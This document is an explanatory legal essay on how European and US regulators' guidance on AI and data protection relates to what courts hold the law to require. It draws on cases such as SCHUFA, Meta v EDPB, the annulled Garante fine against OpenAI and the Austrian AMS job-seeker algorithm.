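# AI safeguards that regulators demand beyond what courts require

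## What courts require and what regulators ask for

Regulators often ask companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) for safeguards that go further than courts later hold the law to require. A data protection authority, which enforces a country's privacy law, might tell a chatbot developer to check its users' ages or to let people keep their posts out of the training data. The developer can comply or challenge the demand. If it complies, a judge will probably never rule on whether the law required the safeguard. If it sues, a judge may decide that question, perhaps years later, or may strike the order down because the wrong authority issued it, leaving the question unanswered.

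The legal minimum is what a court has held, or would hold, the law to require. Until a court rules, nobody knows exactly what it is. A stricter demand is a safeguard that a regulator or standards body asks for beyond the legal minimum. Regulators rarely say that their demands exceed the legal minimum, so people can often recognise a stricter demand only in hindsight.

### Who can advise, order, fine and annul

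In Europe most of these disputes arise under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives every national data protection authority powers to investigate, correct and advise. An authority can demand information, inspect premises and obtain the data a company holds. It can warn or reprimand a company, order it to change a practice in a specified way by a specified date, ban a use of data, and impose fines. Fines for breaching the basic principles or disobeying an order can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can also publish opinions on any question of data protection.

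The same authority writes the advice, investigates breaches and sets fines, so companies have good reason to read its advice closely. But advice does not have the legal effect of an order. The GDPR lets anyone go to court against a "legally binding decision" of an authority that concerns them. General advice is not such a decision, so a company that thinks the advice is wrong usually has to wait for an order before it can ask a judge. This is one reason the legal minimum can stay unknown for years.

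The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is made up of the heads of the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPB publishes guidelines, so that the authorities apply the GDPR in the same way, and opinions on questions that affect more than one country. When authorities disagree over a cross-border case, it can also adopt a decision that binds them, but this affects a company only through the order that a national regulator then issues. Guidelines and opinions are soft law, which means they are not binding by themselves but influence regulators, courts and firms. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *GDPR* (2024), described EDPB guidelines as "not legally binding but … widely followed in the EU".

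In the United States, similar demands come from agencies with other responsibilities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. Both publish guidance, investigate, sue, and settle many cases before trial. A settlement can commit a company to safeguards even though no judge has decided whether the law required them.

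Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), cannot investigate or fine anyone. Their committees write technical documents, which gain legal force only when a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar in that developers choose whether to sign it.

Much of the AI regulation outside the United States and China is not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most capable models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no court can enforce the rest as law. These figures count every provision equally, whether it is a strong statute or a line in a strategy paper.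 Almost every body that evaluates AI models lacked the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

A court can annul a regulator's order and, in doing so, interpret the statute. It rules only on cases brought to it and gives no advance advice. In the EU, challenges to an authority go to the courts of the authority's own country. A national court that is unsure about EU law can ask the Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU interprets the law and sends the case back. Its answer binds the court that asked and other national courts facing a similar issue.

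Higher courts sometimes overturn earlier rulings. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled a decision of the European Data Protection Supervisor, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2025 (CJEU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). Austria's highest administrative court also overturned a lower court's ruling on an algorithm that sorted job seekers by their prospects.

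### The parts of the GDPR behind most disputes

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A forum post under a real name qualifies, and a post under a nickname may qualify too if someone could trace the writer. Data with the names replaced by codes may or may not be personal data. According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, an account of the 2025 judgment on the legal blog Inside Privacy, that depends on the circumstances, such as whether the company that receives the data can reasonably identify the people.

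The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It carries most of the duties and must be able to show it has met them. Before using the data, it needs at least one of the GDPR's six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. Consent is hard to collect from the millions of people whose words appear on the web. Private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI therefore often rely on legitimate interest, as the EDPB noted in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

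Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent, but only if it passes a test with three steps. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which deal with this ground alone, give the fullest account of that test. The EDPB adopted them on 10 November 2026, two years after it put out a draft for consultation. Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on public forum posts. The steps are these:

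1. The company must have a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective" rather than hypothetical.
2. The company must need the data. If it could reasonably reach its goal just as effectively by less intrusive means, perhaps with synthetic text, it cannot rely on legitimate interest.
3. The company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people who wrote the posts. The effect on them counts, and so does what they could reasonably expect, and so do any extra measures that limit the harm. If their side weighs more, the company may not go ahead.

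The EDPB expects the company to carry out and document this assessment before it collects anything.

Many stricter demands start in the third step. No article of the GDPR mentions websites that object to scraping, for example, but a regulator can reason that a company which skips such sites intrudes less on people, and that without this precaution their rights outweigh the company's interest. The regulator then treats an optional precaution as a condition of acting lawfully. A judge applying the same sentence of the GDPR, but striking the balance a little differently, would find that the company acted lawfully without it.

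The GDPR prohibits the use of special category data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions exist for explicit consent and for data the person has "manifestly made public", among others, but not for legitimate interest. A company that scrapes millions of pages will almost certainly collect some special category data, so it needs an exception as well as a legal basis.

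Under the one-stop shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead when the company uses data across borders. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and the EDPB settles disputes they cannot resolve themselves. Exceptions cover purely local matters and urgent provisional measures, which last at most three months. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against the company within the authority's own country.

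### Three kinds of gap

The most common picture of a stricter demand is a regulator interpreting a statute more strictly than a court later does. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance under which a purely commercial interest could not count as a legitimate interest. The authority came into conflict with the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association, which had sold its members' data to sponsors without asking the members. In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* that a commercial interest can qualify under certain conditions. HSF Kramer's *CJEU*, a law firm's note on the case, calls the judgment the end of a five-year saga. The judgment removed the authority's blanket objection to commercial motives, but the association still had to show that it needed to disclose the data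 and that its interest outweighed its members' rights, so the disclosure could still be unlawful.

A regulator can openly recommend a measure without any disagreement about what the statute requires. The GDPR requires a controller to keep personal data accurate. In its July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB recommended that developers do this by scraping from reliable sources, timestamping the data and validating them before training. Skipping the timestamps does not by itself break the law, and the EDPB did not claim that it does. In the same draft, the EDPB wrote that a controller "must" comply with the transparency principle, that it "should" take measures to collect only necessary data, and that such measures "could" include filters or synthetic data. These distinctions are easily lost when a compliance department puts all three in a single checklist.

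The remaining kind is an untested demand, where no court has ruled and the legal minimum is unknown. Such a demand may turn out to be a strict reading of the law or exactly what the law requires. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI in 2024 partly because, in its view, the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training the models behind ChatGPT. No court has decided whether the Garante was right.

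### Annulments that leave the question open

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the OpenAI fine on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the company broke the law. A procedural annulment decides only that the regulator acted in the wrong way, for example by missing a deadline, refusing the company a hearing, or acting without competence (the legal authority to act in that case). The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the case belonged to the Irish authority under the one-stop shop, and left the other nine undecided. The judge explained that competence has to be decided first because, if it depended on the nature of the breach, a court would have to examine the merits to find out whether the regulator had been entitled to act.

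Commentators can misread an annulment when they know only the result. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, stated that it overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, but the judge's written reasons show that it did not. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) was more accurate. It describes the annulment as in practice a defeat on the merits for the Garante, but says the alleged breaches remain undecided and will presumably go to the Irish authority. Whether a court rejects the substance of a decision or annuls it without ruling on the substance may matter little to the company, which does not pay either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to find the legal minimum.

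So a reader can learn little about the law from the outcome of a case alone. To understand any dispute between a regulator and a company, the reader needs to know whether the regulator ordered the safeguard or only advised it, and whether a court has ruled on the safeguard itself, on something else, or not at all.

### Courts that go further than regulators

Courts can also require more than regulators do. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, kept records of people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register deletes this information after six months, but a code of conduct for German credit agencies let them keep it for three years. People on file complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act, so they took the authority to court. The CJEU announced in its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation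 (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that a private agency may not keep the data longer than the public register does, and so must delete them after six months. The Court reasoned that a discharge from debt is meant to let a person back into economic life, and that a record that still counts against them defeats this purpose.

Here the regulator had asked for less than the law required. According to the law firm Ashurst, the competent authority had approved the code of conduct, but the Court held that a code cannot replace a missing legal basis. An agency that followed the approved code exactly would still have broken the law, so a regulator's approval may not protect a company.

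The disputes that reach a judge are not a representative sample of what regulators do, because what a case can show depends on who brings it. A company sues over an order it considers too demanding, so its case can show that the regulator overreached. The SCHUFA complainants sued because the regulator had issued no order, and only a case like theirs was likely to show that the regulator had done too little.

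*CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs*, an account by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, reports that the Hessian authority also argued that the court could not review the merits of its decision. The CJEU rejected that view and held that a national court must be free to examine all of an authority's binding decision, including the merits. Under the same rule, a company ordered to change an AI system can ask a judge to examine whether the law requires the change, as well as whether the regulator followed the proper procedure.

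## The legal force of guidance, and why firms follow it

Regulators issue most of their stricter demands as guidance, which companies usually cannot challenge in court until an order follows. The European rules on this come mostly from cases about workers' illnesses, gambling and banking, and courts now apply those rules to data protection.

### What European courts do with guidance

Salvatore Grimaldi wanted a Belgian fund to recognise his illness as an occupational disease, and two European Commission recommendations from the 1960s were relevant to his claim. In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that recommendations give nobody rights to rely on before a national court, but that national judges "are bound to take them into consideration", especially where they supplement binding EU rules. A judge must therefore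 consider a recommendation but may disagree with it. Guidance can help either side in a case. For example, the Rome court that annulled OpenAI's fine used an EDPB opinion against the regulator.

Getting a court to strike guidance down is harder. The EU treaties allow an action for annulment, a direct request to the EU courts to cancel an EU body's act, only against acts intended to have binding legal effects. Belgium tested this limit by challenging a 2014 Commission recommendation on online gambling, which it called a hidden directive. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to review the recommendation. The Court reasoned that the treaties give the institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade" that is separate from the power to bind, and that the Commission had used mostly non-mandatory wording and expressly left states free to regulate gambling.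 Belgium pointed out that the Dutch and German versions used stronger language, but the Court held that one language version cannot override the rest. It left a narrow exception for a text whose content shows that it is not a genuine recommendation.

Industry can challenge EU guidelines indirectly, through national courts. In September 2017 the French banking regulator, the ACPR, announced that it complied with European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines on how banks design and sell products. The French Banking Federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court held that nobody can bring an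 annulment action against such guidelines, because national authorities may depart from them if they give reasons. But the Court can rule on whether the guidelines are valid when a national court asks, and the federation did not have to show that they concerned it directly and individually. The Court also said its check on whether the EBA had stayed within its powers would be "stringent", partly because guidelines can lead national authorities to press banks to change their practices significantly.

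The EBA won on that check, according to *The Court of Justice of the European Union validates the European Banking* (2021), from the French regulator ACPR. The federation had waited almost four years for the answer. It later challenged EBA guidelines at the Conseil d'État again, but the French judges did not refer that case to the Court of Justice, according to Quelhas's *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*. The indirect route therefore depends on a national judge being willing to refer the case.

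Legal scholars have criticised the logic. Gentile (2021) finds loopholes in the concept of "legally binding effects" on which the scheme rests. A commentary on the judgment, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, calls the reasoning "rather ambiguous" because the Court first finds that the guidelines bind nobody, which would normally rule out review, and then reviews them anyway. Still, the combination makes practical sense, because it stops companies from suing over every guideline as soon as it appears while letting a court correct an agency that has exceeded its powers.

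### Meta, WhatsApp and the EDPB

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, directly challenged in court the EDPB's April 2024 opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of offering users a choice between accepting tracking for advertising and paying a fee. The EDPB concluded that in most cases large platforms could not obtain valid consent this way, and recommended that they offer a free, equivalent alternative without behavioural advertising. Meta argued that the opinion introduced obligations not found in the GDPR and interfered with its freedom to conduct a business, according to CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta’s challenge to EDPB’s ‘consent or pay’ opinion*.

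The General Court dismissed the action in April 2025. It noted that the EDPB had used words such as "should" and "in most cases", and read the opinion as a call for careful consideration "rather than censuring 'consent or pay' models across the board". Meta had also asked for damages. The court refused, finding that Meta had shown neither real damage nor a direct enough causal link to the opinion, according to a notice on Iceland's government portal, Ísland.is' *The Court of Justice of the European Union rejects the claims* (2025). (Despite its title, the ruling came from the lower EU court.)

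Meta appealed to the Court of Justice on 10 July 2025 (LexisNexis, *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order*, 2025), accusing the General Court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning" (MLex, *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court*, 2025). The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

Companies can, however, now challenge the EDPB's binding decisions directly. In 2020 the Irish authority proposed a penalty for WhatsApp, another Meta company, over how it informed people about its use of their data. Other national authorities objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute by finding infringements and ordering the Irish authority to change its proposed measures, including the amount of the fines. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million. The General Court dismissed WhatsApp's action against the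 EDPB in 2022, treating the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. The Court held that the EDPB's decision itself changes the company's legal position, because the national authorities cannot alter its result. The General Court must now decide the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR. According to MLex's *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, the judgment also revives Meta's challenge to its record €1.2 billion fine.

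Because of the new right, a company that could have brought an annulment action but missed the deadline, normally two months, generally cannot challenge the same act later in a national court. A company fined on the basis of an EDPB decision therefore has to consider an action in the EU courts in Luxembourg immediately, as well as its appeal at home.

In Meta's case, the General Court rejected the premise that EDPB opinions bind national authorities. Before that ruling and the WhatsApp judgment, PPC Land's *Advocate General sides with WhatsApp in landmark EDPB accountability case* had suggested that they do, and that the WhatsApp judgment might therefore help companies that object to opinions. The premise has some basis in the GDPR. If a national authority does not follow an EDPB opinion, another authority can take the matter back to the EDPB, which can then adopt a binding decision. An opinion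 can therefore lead to a decision that a company can challenge, but only after an authority has declined to follow the opinion.

*Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* argues that national authorities often treat EDPB readings as mandatory, so guidance works as law without the checks that lawmaking carries. Barczentewicz sees this as an accountability loophole and argues that indirect review will probably come "too little, too late". His claim that the motive is "ideological extremism" goes well beyond his evidence. His point about timing is stronger. Meta can get a ruling on its model by defying the EDPB's opinion and waiting for an order, but it would be running its main business at the risk of a heavy fine while it waited.

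### The French cookie-wall ruling

National courts apply their own rules to their own regulators, and French judges are more willing than the EU courts to review guidance directly. Since 2016 the Conseil d'État has heard challenges to regulators' non-binding texts, known as soft law, when they can have notable economic effects or aim to change behaviour significantly.

In July 2019 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidelines on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and track visitors. It considered "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse cookies, unlawful because the GDPR requires consent to be free and these visitors have no free choice. Trade associations for advertisers, publishers and online retailers sued, and on 19 June 2020 the Conseil d'État struck down that passage. It ruled that the CNIL could not use a soft-law instrument to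 impose a general and absolute ban inferred from the requirement of free consent alone. The judges upheld the other contested points.

The court did not decide whether cookie walls are lawful, so the legal minimum remained unknown. In September 2020 the CNIL rewrote its guidelines to state that a cookie wall may undermine free consent in some cases and that each one needs its own assessment. A publisher could then argue that its planned cookie wall was lawful, but could not be sure of winning.

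"Consent or pay" closely resembles the cookie wall. Hedged wording on it helped the EDPB before the General Court, whereas the CNIL's flat prohibition of cookie walls had failed in Paris. The two courts applied different tests, so the comparison proves little by itself. But it gives regulators an incentive to write "in most cases" where they mean "no", and a compliance officer may well read the two the same way.

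### Binding rules and guidance in the United States

American law draws a similar line in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. To make a binding rule, an agency generally needs power from Congress, and it must publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. It can skip that procedure for an interpretive rule, which sets out how it reads a statute, or a policy statement, which describes how it plans to use its discretion. Neither has the force of law, so to penalise a company, the agency must prove a breach of the statute or of a binding rule.

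American courts, like European ones, usually let a company sue only over an act with legal consequences, but some have looked at how an agency treats its guidance in practice. In 2012 the EEOC issued guidance in which it warned employers against blanket bans on hiring people with criminal records. Texas, which barred people with felony convictions from certain state jobs, sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in *Texas v. EEOC* that Texas could challenge the guidance because it bound EEOC staff and set out how employers could avoid liability. The court also held that the EEOC had no power to issue the guidance, since Congress had let the agency make only procedural rules under the main federal law against job discrimination. The same limit applies to anything the EEOC publishes under that law about hiring algorithms.

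Under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case, American courts also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, in which case the judge checks that the agency stayed within it. Judges may also still give weight to an agency's view according to how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is, a standard from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944).

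*Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for binding rules. The Supreme Court had already held in 2001 that most informal agency interpretations earn only *Skidmore* weight. But before 2024, an agency with rulemaking power could turn a contested reading into a formal rule, and courts had to accept it if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended that. A company that thinks an agency has misread an old statute in applying it to AI now has a better chance in court, whichever form the agency uses, though the company has to consider more than its chance of winning.

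### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a regulator publishes guidance that asks for a safeguard, and no court has ruled on whether the law requires it. The firm can add the safeguard now, at a cost c. Or it can refuse and face a chance q of an investigation. An investigation brings delay and legal costs, L, whoever wins. If the regulator wins, which has a chance w, the firm also pays a fine F. A firm that cares only about expected cost adds the safeguard if

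c < q(L + wF)

Only the fine is multiplied by the regulator's chance of winning, because the firm bears the delay whoever wins. The figures below, which are invented and in millions, illustrate this.

| Invented case | c | q | L | w | F | q(L + wF) | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator has a weak case | 3 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.2 | 15 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Regulator is certain to lose | 3 | 0.3 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 3.6 | Yes |
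| Disputes are quick and cheap | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.4 | No |
| Investigation is unlikely | 3 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.2 | 15 | 1.5 | No |

The firm complies even when it knows that the regulator would lose, because winning would still cost the firm 12 million. A ruling like *Loper Bright* lowers the regulator's chance of winning, w. If w fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost of refusing would fall from 5.85 million to 4.5 million, and the firm would still comply. The strength of the regulator's case changes the firm's decision only when disputes are cheap. If the cost of a dispute, L, were 5 million, the firm would comply only if w were above one in three.

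The model's most serious omission is a third option, which is to ignore the guidance until the regulator contacts the firm and then comply. On the same figures, that would cost 0.3 × 3 million, or 0.9 million, far less than complying at once. It works only if the regulator does not penalize the earlier noncompliance and the safeguard costs no more to add late than early. That may be true of a website notice, but it is much less likely for personal data already used to train an AI model, since removing the data's influence may mean retraining.

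The model also leaves out the effect of a ruling on other firms. A firm that wins in court establishes the law for its competitors too but pays the whole legal bill, so firms challenge guidance less often than they would if they shared the cost. This may be why trade associations brought both French cases. A very large company has more reason to sue, because a favourable ruling covers all its future products. Meta's repeated litigation fits that pattern. The model also leaves out private lawsuits, orders to stop a service, customers who demand proof of compliance, and any benefit the safeguard brings the firm.

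### Evidence from American agencies

The best evidence on whether firms behave this way comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), for which the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in federal agencies, industry and campaign groups. He found that the pressure to follow guidance varies greatly with a firm's position. It is strong where a firm needs the agency's approval before it can sell, as a drug maker does, and where the agency inspects the firm repeatedly, which makes goodwill worth protecting. The firm's compliance staff add to the pressure, since their job and training incline them to follow the agency's text. Fear of enforcement also matters, but how much depends on the chance of detection and the cost of a dispute, much as in the model.

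Parrillo also asked why officials so rarely let firms depart from supposedly optional guidance. He attributed this mostly to ordinary pressures and seldom to a plan to avoid making proper rules. Staff need time to consider each request, and an official who grants one firm an exception faces complaints of favouritism from the others. Connor Raso's earlier count of agency documents, *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010), likewise found little sign that agencies used guidance to avoid rulemaking.

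Critics of the practice care less about motive. Robert Anthony, a law professor, argued as early as 1992 that agencies should not use informal documents to bind the public and should go through rulemaking when they want a binding norm. President Trump adopted much of this view in a 2019 order telling agencies to treat guidance as non-binding, but President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. Parrillo's findings do not answer Anthony's objection, since an official's good intentions do not help a firm that feels compelled to comply. They suggest, however, that a disclaimer on the front page will change little, because the pressure comes mainly from the relationship between firm and agency.

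The study has limits as evidence about AI. Parrillo did not choose his interviewees at random, and he recorded their accounts of why firms comply but did not measure how many do or what it costs them. He also studied American agencies before *Loper Bright*. Most AI developers need no approval before release, which removes one of the pressures he described, but the combined powers of a European data protection authority should strengthen the other pressures.

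### Spain's guidance on AI agents

AI agents show how guidance fills a gap in the law before any case exists. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading email, searching databases and making payments, with little human involvement. The EU's 2024 AI Act does not define the term. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents, which left providers to rely largely on draft standards and their own judgement.

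In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on AI agents and the GDPR. The guidance treats an organisation that deploys an agent as responsible for what the agent does with personal data, and recommends controls on what the agent can access, what it keeps in memory and when a person should intervene.

Some of these points have a firmer legal basis than others. Suppose a travel company's agent reads a customer's inbox to rebook a cancelled flight and opens a message about a friend's illness. As the controller, the company cannot blame the software, and the GDPR forbids it to keep personal data longer than necessary. But no court has decided how long the agent may keep the message, whether the company must stop the agent from opening it, or which actions need a person's approval, so the AEPD's advice on those questions is untested.

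The pressure to follow the guidance differs from firm to firm. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, would investigate a bank based in Madrid, so the bank's risk of enforcement is substantial. A frontier AI company with its main EU establishment in Dublin answers first to the Irish authority under the GDPR's one-stop shop, so it faces less risk from the AEPD. It may still follow the guidance if its Spanish business customers write the AEPD's recommendations into their contracts.

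A court will probably reach these questions only if a company contests a sanction that follows a complaint and an investigation. Spanish judges would then have to interpret the GDPR themselves, perhaps with help from the EU Court of Justice. EU law would not oblige them to take the AEPD's guidance into account, even if many companies had built their agents around it, because the duty laid down in *Grimaldi* concerns texts from EU bodies.

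## Human involvement in automated decisions

The Spanish guidance on AI agents advises companies on when a person should step in. Article 22 of the GDPR has covered a closely related question since 2018, and several courts have ruled on the article. The Court of Justice (CJEU) read it more broadly than the credit industry had. An Austrian court cleared a system that the regulator had banned five years earlier.

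### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has one of these effects.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human involvement.
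2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.
3. The decision must have a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or a similarly significant one, such as denying someone a loan.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for special category data.

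Most disputes are about the second condition. If a member of staff makes the final decision, the organisation can argue that Article 22 does not apply, so it needs no exception and does not have to provide these safeguards. A court then has to work out whether that person really made the decision.

### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began work in 2016 on a statistical model called AMAS, a German abbreviation for "labour market opportunities assistance system". The fullest account comes from Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The model calculated each job seeker's probability of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional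 job market and the length of the current spell with AMS.

The result placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances of finding work. AMS wanted to spend most on the middle group. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that the idea was that people with good chances would find work by themselves and people with very poor chances might not find it even with help, so support would make the most difference for those in between. According to PPC Land, people in the low group could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training.

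An adviser was to use the group as the starting point for an interview with the job seeker about the person's prospects and obstacles, and then make the final decision on the group and the support. If the job seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this. The model took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing, so the adviser had to consider them.

AMS piloted AMAS from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it from that date, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that a public body needed a law specifically allowing this profiling, because the score added new information about a person, and that the statute on AMS described its tasks only in general terms. It also argued that AMAS made automated decisions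 under Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but considered that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that nobody could check compliance with them. It also could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone.

AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. The article did not apply because the AMS guidelines, which the court considered binding within AMS, required an interview and left the decision to the adviser. The authority had warned that advisers with shorter consultation times would routinely copy the score. The court replied that this concerned how well AMS supervised its staff, not whether the processing was lawful. On this reasoning, an organisation could avoid Article 22 largely by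 instructing staff to make the final decision themselves.

### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

The authority appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the CJEU to decide a German case about the credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A woman whose loan application had failed wanted SCHUFA to explain her credit score. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against the agency, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023.

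The CJEU held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. It rejected the narrower reading, under which SCHUFA only prepares the score and the bank makes the decision. The Wiesbaden court found that the bank refused a loan in almost every case where the score was insufficient.

The CJEU rejected the narrow reading mainly because it would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its logic, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain that logic, because it generally did not know it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so the organisation breaks the law even if the person never objects.

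The ruling changes the effect of the word "solely". A credit score is always the product of automated processing alone, so the "solely" condition is easy to meet once a court treats the score as the decision. The outcome then depends on how heavily the score's recipients rely on it. The ruling raised the legal minimum above what the Hessian authority had been prepared to enforce.

### The reversal and the final annulment

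Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the Austrian judgment of 2020. It first rejected the authority's main reason for the ban, holding that the stricter Austrian rule for state authorities did not apply because AMS advises job seekers without using powers of compulsion. Under the GDPR it was enough that the statute clearly described AMS's task, even though it did not mention the model and the data included health data.

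On Article 22, however, the lower court had used the wrong test. It should have asked whether the calculated value decisively determined a job seeker's group. The adviser's final say did not settle this, because the bank also had the final say in the SCHUFA case. Even if guidelines and training showed that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, the value could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so it had to hear the case again. If the value was decisive, AMS would need a law that permitted the automated decision and protected job seekers, and its own statute contained no such provision.

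The Federal Administrative Court applied the new test on 1 September 2025, and AMS won again. According to PPC Land's account of the evidence, AMS had trained advisers to assess prospects independently and allowed them to correct the value, and the software could not overwrite a correction. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification, and every regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result. AMS also monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if they simply accepted the output, and ombudsmen handled complaints. The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", and that advisers were sometimes obliged to depart from the value.

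| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, August 2020 | Can it be ruled out that advisers rely on the score alone? | No, so Article 22 applies |
| Federal Administrative Court, December 2020 | Does a person intervene at all? | Yes, so Article 22 does not apply |
| Supreme Administrative Court, December 2023 | Does the score decisively determine the group? | Unknown; the lower court must find the facts |
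| Federal Administrative Court, September 2025 | Does the score decisively determine the group? | No, so Article 22 does not apply |

The 2025 ruling shows that an organisation can meet the SCHUFA test, but it is weaker evidence on whether advisers would have resisted the score. The court relied mostly on how AMS had designed the process. AMS never introduced the compulsory version, so nobody could observe advisers using it under normal work pressure. The court also found "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive, although the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to prove its own compliance. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow algorithmic recommendations, and experience in Poland gave that concern some support. Job centres there also sorted unemployed people into three groups by computer, and staff changed fewer than one result in a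 hundred.

Even if advisers rarely changed the scores, the reason could be that the scores are usually right. A better check would be to give the score to some advisers and withhold it from others with similar clients, or to insert a few plainly wrong scores and count how many the advisers correct. No court in the case required such a check.

### The project ended before the case did

The final annulment did not bring AMAS back. AMS had deleted all the data in autumn 2020 because it understood the ban to cover storage as well as use, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said this destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million. He also said that AMS would not revive the project after so long, and that anyone building such a tool now would probably choose AI over AMAS's regression model. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules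 Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool, which AMS no longer had.

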